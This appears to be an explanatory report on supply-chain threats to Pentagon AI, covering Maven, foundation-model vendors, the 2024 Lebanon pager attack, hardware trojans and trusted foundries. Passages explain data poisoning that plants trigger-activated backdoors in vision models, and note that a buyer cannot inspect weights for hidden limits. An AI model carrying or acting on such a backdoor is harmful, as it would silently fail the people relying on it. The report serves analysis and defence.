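# Supply-chain compromise of military AI: chips, models, training data and the Pentagon's response

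## What supply-chain compromise means for a military AI system

Supply-chain compromise is the deliberate alteration of a product, or one of its components, before or during delivery to the buyer. In artificial intelligence (AI), the component may be a chip, a file of training images or a few lines of free software. Armed forces have reason to worry about all of these because they make few of them. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) buys most of its AI from commercial companies, which depend on foreign chip plants, text and pictures from the public web, and code that strangers maintain.

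US forces already use such products in combat. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI platform, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and strike targets. A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Another official said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

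### The layers of one system

Suppose an analyst at a headquarters opens an image-analysis tool on a classified network. The tool draws a yellow box around something in drone video that may be a missile launcher, and the analyst types a question about whether a similar vehicle has been there before. Most parts of this imaginary tool have counterparts in Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies several of Maven's suppliers.

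The analyst sees the application, which includes the map, the boxes, the buttons and the rules about who may open which feed. A defence software contractor usually writes it. For Maven, the contractor is Palantir, a data-integration company. The version of its software at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

The models sit underneath the application. The yellow box comes from a computer-vision model, a fairly narrow program trained to recognise particular objects in images. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced such models for Maven. The typed question goes to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt and build products on. Only a handful of companies make the leading ones. Anthropic's Claude was Maven's foundation model until 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified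 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that both also joined Google's Gemini in August on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal.

A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer first sets the weights in pretraining. Software feeds the model huge quantities of text or images, checks its predictions (of the next word in a sentence, say) and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve them. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as labelled photographs of military vehicles, to make the model better at one job. Different companies may do the pretraining and the fine-tuning,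 so a finished model can have several makers.

Many leading developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, but anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In its announcement *Open Models, Closed Environments*, the American chip company NVIDIA offers US agencies its Nemotron models on roughly these terms through Palantir, so that an agency can keep customising a model inside its own network. Chinese developers are strong in this part of the market. In 2025, downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, overtook downloads of American ones, according to *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026). A contractor looking for a cheap model on which to build an image tool would quickly come across Chinese ones.

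Training data comes from many sources. Foundation models are trained on web text, books and code. Vision models need labelled images, which may come from the military's own sensors, commercial vendors or academic collections. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) gives the example of a university website that holds public datasets for testing image recognition. The university may have made the datasets or may only host files that outsiders uploaded, and a company that builds on them should know which.

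An attacker who gets material into such a collection can attempt data poisoning, which means planting examples to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The imaginary tool might find launchers correctly in every acceptance test but miss any launcher with a certain pattern painted on its roof. Sherman points out that standard data protections such as encryption and access controls are the wrong remedy here. They keep outsiders away from a file, but the file may have been poisoned from the start.

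This has led to interest in provenance, a record of where a part, dataset or model came from and who handled or changed it. Engineers already use checksums, short codes computed from a file that no longer match if the file changes. In March 2026, New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* with the US National Security Agency and other partner agencies. The guidance cautions that a matching checksum shows only that a copy is the same as the one the publisher posted, not whether someone altered the data before publication.

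Most of the tool's code will come from software libraries that its engineers download. These are ready-made packages for tasks such as opening an image file or running a model on a chip, and many are open-source projects that volunteers and companies maintain together. Brackett writes that nearly every AI system, including the leading commercial models, depends on such packages.

All of this runs on computers, often rented from a cloud company such as Amazon, which keeps separate facilities for government work. Harper reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon could not use ordinary commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. He wants Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate.

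The machines contain AI chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which speed up training on large datasets by carrying out many calculations at once. American firms such as NVIDIA design the leading GPUs, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. The machines also contain ordinary components, including memory, network cards, power supplies and older kinds of chip. Brackett singles out the field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after purchase. Defence systems need these older chips, but policymakers have mostly overlooked them. They come from older production lines, in which China has used state money to build large capacity. Simple parts can matter a great deal, as Israel showed when it hid explosives in pagers before its 2024 attack on Hezbollah.

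The layers are also hard to separate. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir had used Claude to build some of Maven's prompts and workflows. Removing the model therefore meant reworking part of the application too.

### Why the Pentagon buys commercial technology

Before the mid-1990s the Pentagon relied heavily on military specifications, which could dictate an item's exact design and how it was made. Defense Secretary William Perry reversed this preference in a June 1994 memo, *Specifications & Standards*. Programme managers were to state what a product must do, and could prescribe a military design only as a last resort and with a waiver. Perry wanted access to the newest commercial technology, lower costs and a wider base of firms able to supply the armed forces. He put the design cycle for commercial technology at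 three to four years, compared with eight to ten for the Pentagon's own, which meant that many military systems were out of date before they entered service. That October Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push* explains that the act requires agencies to frame their needs so that commercial products can meet them wherever practicable.

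The argument is stronger for AI. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* reports a 2026 speech in which General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed to a widening gap between the military and the private companies that do much of the most advanced work. In 1994 an officer could often choose a military radio instead of a commercial one, but an officer who wants a leading foundation model must in practice choose among companies.

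Perry's policy tied the armed forces to an industry that was spreading its factories and programmers around the world, and Congress came to see this as a danger. A defence act of October 2008, the earliest supply-chain law listed in the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), required a report on "trusted defense systems". In that report, delivered in December 2009, the Pentagon found that the globalisation of the information technology industry had made military systems and networks more vulnerable, and that suppliers might introduce counterfeit or malicious code. The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee (2010) accepted the finding and concluded that the defence secretary needed the power to exclude a risky source.

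That power became law in January 2011. The law defined "supply chain risk" much more narrowly than officials now use the phrase. According to Arnold & Porter's *Congress Expands Department of Defense Authority to Exclude Companies* (2011), a law firm's note to clients, the term meant the danger of an adversary trying to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. An image-analysis tool on a classified network would very likely qualify as such a system. But the lawmakers had tampering in mind, and a supplier who stops shipping or a vendor who openly refuses a customer's terms has not tampered with anything.

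### Compromise, foreign dependency and supplier control

Public debate tends to group three different worries under one label. One of them, compromise as defined in 2011, has already happened to civilian AI software. In 2024 someone tampered with a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed malware that used their machines to mine cryptocurrency. The motive was apparently money, and NCSC-NZ's guidance, which describes the case in a few lines, mentions no military victim. The case is therefore evidence that the route works, but not that a hostile state has used it against an army. Still, the engineers behind the imaginary tool would have downloaded the package in the same good faith as everyone else.

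Foreign dependency is reliance on a foreign supplier who could cut off or degrade supply, whether or not anyone has tampered with the product. AI chips are the obvious example. Gaskins, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defense*, a briefing from the Pentagon's industrial-policy office, puts the US share of advanced chip capacity at 0% in 2022 and cites a forecast of 28% by 2032. Most production takes place in East Asia, and a conflict there could stop the supply of AI chips entirely. The chips already installed might all be sound, and the analyst's tool would keep working at first. The trouble would come when the Pentagon needed spares or wanted to give the tool to ten times as many people.

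Supplier control is a vendor's power to limit, change or withdraw its own product, and the vendor may well be American. CSIS reports that when Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated their July 2025 contract, Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. Vincent quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 2026.

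The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms, but the courts have since had to consider something closer to sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised under the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A judge in California had ruled against the Pentagon over a parallel designation. Secretly building a model to fail at certain tasks would be a form of compromise, but writing the same limits into a contract would not, because the buyer would know about them. A buyer who can't inspect billions of weights may find it hard to establish whether a model has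 hidden limits.

The worries are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A new chip plant in Arizona would reduce the dependence on Taiwan but would not fix a poisoned dataset. Checking a library's digital signature can catch a tampered copy but can't ensure that a supplier delivers. A remedy for one worry can even make another worse. If the Pentagon runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can no longer withdraw it or change it through an update, which removes much of the supplier's control. But if the weights contain a backdoor, running the model also puts that backdoor on the Pentagon's servers.

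Pentagon officials currently favour buying from several vendors as the remedy. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute with Anthropic, since any one developer might fall behind the others. That seems right but incomplete. With three models available, no single company can delay the work by refusing a contract term. But all three may run on chips from the same Taiwanese plants and may have been trained on many of the same web pages, and each adds software and subcontractors that somebody has to check.

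Fear of compromise could slow the military's adoption of commercial AI, or it could mainly change which suppliers get the orders. If a tool needs evidence that every dataset, library and chip in it is trustworthy before it may go onto a classified network, it may arrive late or not at all, and a small company may decide that selling to the military isn't worth the effort. But there may be little delay if officials bar the supplier they distrust and order from another, usually an American one. The events of 2026 look more like the second outcome, since Maven's user base doubled during the months when the Pentagon was removing Claude from it. However, a war was driving up demand, and rival models of similar quality were on sale. Not every chip or component will have a comparable substitute.

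## The 2024 pager attack in Lebanon and what it shows

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria, and hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group that had been exchanging fire with Israel since October 2023. Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had hidden explosives in the devices and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged Israel's responsibility that November. The operation did not involve AI, but within days American politicians cited it as a warning about foreign electronics. Whether that warning applies to the Pentagon depends on how Mossad carried out the operation.

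### How Mossad became the supplier

Most of the detail about the attack comes from Israeli officials and former agents, who had reason to make the operation look flawless. Reuters relied on a Lebanese source, photographs of a dismantled battery and archived web pages, so its findings are a partial check on the Israeli account.

Mossad began slipping walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015, before the pagers, according to a Washington Post reconstruction in Stars and Stripes (2024). Each had an oversized battery pack, a hidden explosive and a transmission system that let Israel listen to Hezbollah's communications. For nine years, Israel used the radios only to listen. In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, a retired Mossad agent said that Hezbollah had bought more than 16,000 of them at a price that was good but not low enough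 to look suspicious.

Work on the pagers began in 2022. Hezbollah feared that Israel could turn its mobile phones into listening devices, and Mossad had learned that the group was buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo's own models were too slim to hold a bomb, so Mossad designed a thicker one, the AR-924. Another retired agent told CBS News that the agency's director was furious when he saw it and said nobody would buy such a big device.

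Mossad also needed a respectable brand to sell the pager under. Gold Apollo's chairman told reporters that a former employee and her boss had approached him about three years earlier to discuss a licence. He allowed them to design their own products and sell them under the Gold Apollo brand. The AR-924 did not impress him, but he put it on his company's website, and he says he knew nothing of the plot. BAC Consulting in Hungary, one of the front companies, also made ordinary pagers for ordinary clients, according to the New York Times reporting that Israel Hayom's *NYT* (2024) summarises. Israeli officials told the Post that Mossad had the AR-924 assembled in Israel, though Reuters could not establish where it was assembled.

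The new battery was not on the market, so a careful buyer who looked it up would find nothing. "Not finding anything is not good," a former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters. *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), the Reuters investigation published in Dawn, describes how the agents created an online record for the battery. In September 2023, pages about the pager and its battery appeared on a website that claimed a Gold Apollo licence and gave the Hong Kong address of a company that did not exist. Two online battery shops then appeared, both listing the battery in their catalogues.

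Hezbollah heard about the pager from a saleswoman it already trusted who, according to the Israeli accounts, did not know she was helping Mossad. A person familiar with Hezbollah's inquiry told Reuters that the seller kept cutting the price until the group's procurement manager accepted, while the agent interviewed by CBS said the first batch was a free upgrade. The fake advertising led other customers to ask for the pager, and Mossad put them off by quoting high prices. Hezbollah took about 5,000 pagers and began handing them out in February 2024.

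The bomb was inside each pager's battery pack. Reuters describes a thin sheet with six grams of PETN, a powerful explosive, squeezed between two battery cells, with a strip of highly flammable material as the detonator. A standard detonator is a small metal cylinder that shows up on an X-ray, but this one contained no metal. When the pagers arrived, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners, which found nothing, and Israeli officials believe it also took some apart. The explosive and its wrapping filled about a third of the pack, so the battery held far less power than its weight suggested. Hezbollah eventually noticed that the battery was draining too fast, but it kept issuing pagers until hours before the attack.

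By September Mossad feared discovery. Netanyahu later said that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for inspection, and that this brought the attack forward. On the afternoon of 17 September, the pagers displayed a notice in Arabic that an encrypted message had arrived. To read it, users had to press two buttons, which required both hands and set off the explosive. Less than a minute later, a remote command set off thousands of other pagers, whether or not anyone had touched them.

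Reported death tolls vary. On 19 September, the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2024), reported at least 32 dead. Reuters reported 39 in October, and CBS News later reported about 30. This report uses the Secretary-General's count of at least 40 dead, including two children, and more than 3,400 injured over both days, from the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2024), dated 13 November. The retired agents told CBS News that they had calibrated the charge on dummies so that it would hurt only the person holding the pager, but Mossad could not see who that person was. Herb Lin (2024), in *Reflections on the Lebanon Pager Attack*, doubts an Israeli television report that the attackers knew each target's location, since a pager would have to transmit constantly to reveal it.

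### Could someone do this to the Pentagon?

Hezbollah could not simply order from a manufacturer. The United States lists it as a terrorist organisation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *Exploding Pagers, Supply Chain Vulnerability and Strategies to Reduce Risk* (2024), and the group would not buy from Israel or Israel's allies. PBS's *Survivors of Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah last year struggle to recover* reports that the front companies sold the devices to Hezbollah's commercial associates. Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, thinks it was decisive that Hezbollah had no established relationships with reputable firms and that its intermediaries were either Israeli or compromised by Israel.

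The Pentagon can deal with the maker directly and send people to inspect the plant. Its position is stronger still for AI chips, because only a few well-known companies design the leading GPUs. An unknown seller offering a rival to NVIDIA's best chip at half the price would struggle to sell it. More ordinary server parts are riskier. Representative Pat Fallon told Fox News in September 2024 that counterfeit hardware was reaching the US government through "gray market" sellers, who trade outside the manufacturer's authorised channels. A repair shop looking for a discontinued network card is much closer to Hezbollah's position than an official ordering a new data centre.

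Mossad also controlled manufacturing, so it could design the battery around the bomb. A front company could not do this with an advanced GPU, because hardly anyone besides TSMC can make one. The attacker would have to recruit people inside an existing plant or coerce its owners, and then alter the circuits. Power supplies and cables are much easier to make, and a state whose factories already produce them for the American market would not need a front company. *Exploding Pagers Sound Global Alarm on Supply-Chain Security* (Martin and Newman, 2024) cites figures from Govini, a data firm, showing that the US Navy reduced Chinese supplies in its "critical technologies" supply chains by some 40% in 2023, while the Air Force and other defence agencies became more dependent on China. This dependence gives an attacker opportunities to tamper, but it is not evidence of tampering.

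An attacker without a factory can intercept finished goods on their way to the customer. The US National Security Agency did this to a Cisco router bound for a Syrian telecommunications company, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the security writer Bruce Schneier cites in *Israel's Pager Attacks Have Changed the World*. Lin considers interception too laborious for an attack on the general public, since someone has to open, alter and reseal every package, but he thinks it makes sense against a small number of high-value people. This is less reassuring for the Pentagon than for ordinary consumers. The machines that run a classified model are few, expensive and attractive targets, so an enemy might need to intercept only a handful of shipments to compromise them.

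The attack was large because bulk buying had put the same pager in the hands of thousands of people. Mossad had turned other customers away, so outsiders were unlikely to take one apart. NVIDIA's chips, by contrast, go to many commercial buyers, any of whom could discover the tampering if an attacker altered every chip. To alter only the military's share, an attacker would have to know which units were going there, which would be easier with equipment built specially for government data centres.

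Software is more uniform than hardware. Maven's 100,000 users share a few foundation models, so an alteration to one model could reach everyone who uses it without any physical delivery. The Pentagon now buys from several vendors, which limits the damage from any one model. Hezbollah also used more than one kind of device, but both its pagers and its radios came from Mossad.

The remaining condition was the failure of inspection, though Hezbollah was not especially careless. It screened the pagers with airport scanners, but Mossad had designed them to pass that test. Anyone who researched the product online would have found pages that Mossad's agents had planted. The Pentagon has better laboratories, and comparing the battery's weight with its output might well have exposed the pager. Paul Christensen, a battery expert at Newcastle University, told Reuters that there was "a significant amount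 of unaccounted for mass". However, an altered chip or a model with a backdoor has no such discrepancy in weight, and it may meet every specification until it is triggered. The Pentagon's advantage over Hezbollah is therefore probably smallest in the components that matter most for AI.

Even an attacker who can meet all these conditions may hold back. *About those pagers* (The Daily Parker, 2024) quotes the hardware researcher Bunnie Huang, who argues that exploding batteries are rare because they damage public trust, not because they are technically hard to make. The method is also hard to reuse. "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that," one of the retired agents told CBS News. China has more to lose than Israel did, since it sells electronics to most of the world and a single proven case of sabotage could drive away many customers. That risk might matter little to China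 in a war over Taiwan.

Spying has less of this drawback, because a listening device can succeed without ever being discovered. Stratfor's *Israel's Pager Attack Renews Focus on Supply Chains' Physical Security* (2024) predicts that few security services will have both the will and the ability to copy the explosions, but many will find new ways to tamper with devices for surveillance. The walkie-talkies fit this pattern, since Israel listened through them for nine years and detonated them on a single day. A comparable operation against an American AI system, if one is under way, is more likely to be copying data than waiting to blow something up.

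### Reactions in Washington

Martin and Newman quote Representative Seth Moulton as saying, "If Israel can do this, China can do it too." Melanie Hart, who had recently left the State Department, told them that relying on other nations for key technology gives them "a back door into everything you do". In *Exploding Pagers and the Tech Race with China*, Mike Gallagher, the former chairman of the House committee on China, took the attack as a lesson about software and connected machines. He then went on television to urge Americans to "map our supply chain in great detail" (Carnahan, 2024).

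Moulton is right about the method, though Schneier points out that none of its elements was new. Israel killed a Hamas bomb maker with a booby-trapped phone in 1996, and in 2019 the FBI set up a company that sold supposedly secure phones to criminals so it could eavesdrop on them. The Lebanon attack showed that a patient state can become an enemy's supplier on a large scale and go undetected for years. It is not evidence that China or anyone else has altered a chip or model in an American military system, since that would require an altered chip or model, or at least good intelligence about one.

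Hart's argument fits the case less well, because Hezbollah did not knowingly depend on Israel. It had something like an origin ban of its own, and Mossad evaded it by selling under a Taiwanese name. A rule against products from a hostile country helps only if the buyer can find out where the product really comes from.

Axios' *Supply chain terror* also predicted that supply-chain warfare would last, but treated the specifics of this attack as unique to Israel's intelligence capabilities and to the financial and logistical limits of a group like Hezbollah. It described products sold to the public as the wider danger, and called it unlikely that the Pentagon would buy thousands of explosive-filled pagers for its senior leaders. That argument is convincing for whole devices, but less so for a component that a subcontractor's subcontractor bought. Gallagher's request for a map suggests that the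 Pentagon does not know where all such components come from.

The attack appears to have prompted more discussion than rule changes in the United States. No Pentagon regulation or act of Congress seems to cite it as a reason. Money may be part of the explanation. Tom Katsioulas, a chip-security specialist who advises the Commerce Department, said that everybody wants security but "nobody's going to pay for it." He told Martin and Newman that a rigorous security system would cost only $5 million to $10 million per chip plant. His critics reply that the cost climbs steeply once the hundreds or thousands of other companies in a chip's supply chain have to join.

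The SAFE Supply Chains Act, a bill against buying electronics from unauthorised sellers, is the closest thing to a legislative response, though it predates the attack. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Peters Introduce Bill to Safeguard U.S. Supply Chains, Cybersecurity* (2024) announced it in July 2024, citing the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The sponsors reintroduced it the following spring, this time aimed at the Pentagon. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Peters, Fallon, Khanna Introduce Bill to Bolster Defense Cybersecurity* (2025) gives cyberattack as the danger. The bill could help against the grey market that Fallon described, but it would not have stopped the AR-924, because the pager's sellers had a licence from Gold Apollo.

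## Tampering with chips, and how trusted foundries are meant to prevent it

To alter an advanced chip, an attacker has to break into someone else's production chain, whereas Mossad built its own pager. The chain has many possible entry points. Most companies that design chips own no factory and send the finished design to a foundry, a plant that makes chips for other firms. Other companies supply the design software, packaging and testing. The Pentagon has focused on securing foundries for about two decades, but in 2023 an expert panel concluded that modern foundries were already among the safest links in the chain.

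### From design file to loading dock

Engineers first describe what a chip should do in a specialised programming language. Design software turns this code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. Most firms also license ready-made blocks, such as a memory controller, from other companies. An attacker could add a few lines to the code, hide something in a licensed block or corrupt the design software. Each of these attacks requires access to files but not to a factory, and a dishonest employee or a hacked network can provide that access.

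Checking a design is difficult even for a customer with a contractual right to see it. When the Pentagon commissioned a new chip for military GPS receivers, it required the contractors to hand over all their design information. Licensing terms excluded some critical blocks of the design, which limited the government's ability to rebuild and verify it. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) describes the case. Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, carried out the review for Congress with 27 experts from government, industry and universities.

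The foundry next turns the layout into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Anyone who can change the layout file on its way to the foundry, or on the foundry's own computers, can change every chip made from those masks. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), one person with access to the files could do this alone, because the plant would then manufacture the altered design as usual.

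Fabrication is harder to corrupt. Machines build up the circuit layer by layer on a silicon wafer, and an attacker would have to interfere with one of the steps, for example by changing the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how each part of the silicon conducts. That takes process engineers, probably several. A leading-edge plant measures its wafers constantly to keep defects down, and Coleman's panel thought it would be "extremely difficult" to alter a chip there without detection.

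The wafers then often go to another company, which cuts them into chips and seals each one in a package with its electrical connections. An attacker at the packaging plant could substitute a different chip or add a second one. Final testers could pass bad parts, and whoever loads the settings and firmware (built-in software) could load the wrong ones. The panel rated the risk of alteration as high for design, packaging, testing and configuration, but medium to low for mask-making and wafer fabrication.

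Finished parts still pass through distributors, board makers and server assemblers. Someone in a warehouse can swap parts without knowing how to design a chip. A state can also open a parcel, as the leaked documents about the Cisco router describe.

### Trigger and payload

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit that stays inactive until some condition occurs. Its trigger detects that condition, which might be a particular number passing through the chip or a certain count of clock ticks. Its payload is the resulting effect, such as leaking a cryptographic key, making the chip wear out early or giving an ordinary program powers reserved for the operating system.

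Ordinary testing does not find the tampering because the chip behaves normally until it receives the trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

It would be hard to make a trojan in an AI chip respond to what an image shows, because a GPU mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it performs the same operations whether the picture shows a missile launcher or a school bus. A trojan could plausibly shut down the server that runs the imaginary image-analysis tool, or leak data from it. But an attacker who wanted the tool to miss one type of launcher could do that much more easily by tampering with the model's training data.

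Dorschel and colleagues showed how small a trojan can be. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation, and every manufacturing process has its own library of them. In 2023, a team led by Puschner published electron-microscope images of four chips, with a few cells exchanged in each design, so that others could practise finding the changes. The chips came from four generations of technology, from 90 nanometres down to 28 (smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer features). Dorschel and colleagues later used these images to study which cells an inspector would struggle to tell apart. They averaged many pictures of each cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers.

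All four libraries contained pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, from the back of the chip. Most pairs were opposites: one cell outputs a 1 wherever the other outputs a 0. The 28-nanometre library had noticeably more lookalikes than the older ones. The researchers then put a trojan into Ibex, a small open-source processor, by swapping cells for their lookalikes. The trojan gave a program privileges it should not have had, and images of the kind used in 2023 would not reveal it.

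Detection has also improved. The same study's method found every exchanged cell in the 2023 collection, with fewer false alarms than the earlier method on three of the four chips. However, Puschner's team had chosen its swaps more or less at random, and a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid those cells, which they could do with very little loss of space or speed. They considered only visual inspection, so electrical tests or a microscope technique that shows doping might still expose some of the swaps, though these methods would be more expensive.

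Another approach is to catch the trojan when it activates. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) describes a checking circuit that uses error-correcting codes, extra bits that no longer match if the data changes. In a test on one processor design, run on a reprogrammable chip, the circuit caught every activation with no false alarms and added less than 1% to the logic. The result is encouraging, but a GPU is much more complicated, and only its maker can build in such a circuit.

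The 2026 study and the panel differ mainly over how often an attacker could get to a chip's layout file. Dorschel and colleagues assume the attacker already has, while the panel thought the best foundries guard these files too well for that to happen often. Still, some of the panel's confidence came from how closely these foundries measure their wafers, and they couldn't detect tampering that way if the wafer matched an altered file.

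### How many chips to destroy

To see every cell, an inspector has to grind or etch the chip away and photograph what remains under an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues note that gentler methods either need a particle accelerator as a light source or can't show enough detail. A buyer can therefore examine only a sample of the chips.

If a fraction p of the chips in a large shipment is altered and a laboratory takes apart n chips chosen at random, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% of the chips are altered and the laboratory destroys 100, it has about a 63% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% are altered, the chance drops to about 10%.

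A buyer who wanted a 95% chance would have to destroy 299 chips in the first case and 2,995 in the second. If they were AI processors at $30,000 each, the loss would be about $9 million or $90 million.

All these figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the 63% chance of detection falls to 39%. If the attacker used lookalike cells that the laboratory can't recognise, it has no chance of detecting them, however many chips it destroys.

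The stage of the attack therefore determines what kind of inspection is worth paying for. A change to the masks affects every chip made from them, so testing one chip is enough if the laboratory can detect the change. Chips swapped in a warehouse may be crude and easy to recognise, but if there are only ten in a shipment of 10,000, a sample of 100 will probably miss them. An attacker can also tamper with the boxes after the sampling is done.

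### Counterfeits and disputed implants

Counterfeit chips are a different and much better documented problem. A counterfeit is a part sold as something it isn't, such as a used chip from a scrapped circuit board with a new date printed on it, or a cheap commercial part relabelled as a military one. The seller wants money, and the danger is that the part fails, not that an enemy controls it. In 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the defence supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. That year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, used a fictitious company to buy 16 military-grade parts online and found that none was genuine.

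Counterfeiters are most successful with parts that are out of production, and inspectors can often catch a fake by looking for sanded surfaces or running the part at high temperature. These checks wouldn't find a trojan, because the chip containing it would come in a genuine package from the genuine maker. They also wouldn't flag an authentic chip from one of the Chinese manufacturers that Congress has barred.

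The public evidence for deliberate implants is far thinner. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on server boards that subcontractors made for Supermicro, an American company. It wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three named companies denied the story, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

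There also appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a hardware trojan in an American military system. There may be none, or any that exist may have gone unrecognised, and the public record gives little basis for deciding which. Chinese officials, who have voiced suspicions about NVIDIA's chips, face the same difficulty.

### Trusted foundries

Because inspection is so unreliable, the Pentagon has mostly tried to control who makes the chip. The main rule is Instruction 5200.44, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) dates to November 2012. It applies to national security systems and other critical military and intelligence systems. As quoted in the Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program*, it requires the Pentagon to use an accredited supplier for chips in those systems that are "custom-designed, custom-manufactured, or tailored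 for a specific DoW military end use". The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits designers, mask makers, packagers, test houses and brokers as well as foundries.

A trusted foundry is a chip plant with this accreditation, usually a commercial plant with extra controls. People with security clearances oversee the handling of masks and wafers, and staff keep a chain of custody for each order. The most important trusted foundry is GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, which acquired the role along with IBM's chip business in a 2014 deal. According to Coleman's review, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business.

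Defense and Munitions, a trade magazine, calls the current contract the third consecutive ten-year one. It has a spending ceiling of $3.1 billion but began with an award of $17.3 million. Guaranteed access is a large part of what the Pentagon is buying, because its orders are too small to interest most manufacturers. An older paper from NDIA, a defence industry association, put the Pentagon's share of chip consumption below 1%.

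DMEA says that a trusted source prevents tampering, among other things. But Coleman's panel found that the system mainly keeps secrets, and that it "assumes but does not verify" that the plant's commercial practices protect the chip from alteration. The panel considered it reasonable to believe that cleared employees haven't sabotaged a chip, but impossible to prove. A trusted foundry is therefore a good place to make a chip with a classified design, but it offers weaker protection against a trojan that was already in a licensed block when the design reached the foundry.

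The system has also fallen behind the technology. In March 2023 DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process, and at the time of the review there was no plan to accredit anything more advanced. The GPS programme provides clear evidence that security rules can delay a military chip. Its chip needed a process that no accredited plant then offered, and the Pentagon refused the programme's requests for an exemption. The programme drew up its own safeguards and eventually won approval for them. It also had to persuade officials that a chip whose military features appear only after manufacture should not be subject to export controls on weapons technology. Getting access to a commercial foundry took more than two years. The programme could not have ordered from another supplier, because its studies had found no workable alternative.

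### Quantifiable assurance

The Pentagon's proposed alternative is quantifiable assurance, which means accepting chips from commercial plants based on measured evidence about each design and part. Coleman's panel described the difference as trusting data instead of humans. A modern plant records almost everything that happens to a wafer, and reviewers can search those records for signs of interference. For example, if a batch sat unexpectedly for two days between steps, someone may have had time to tamper with it, and if the plant made more chips than the customer ordered, someone may be copying the design.

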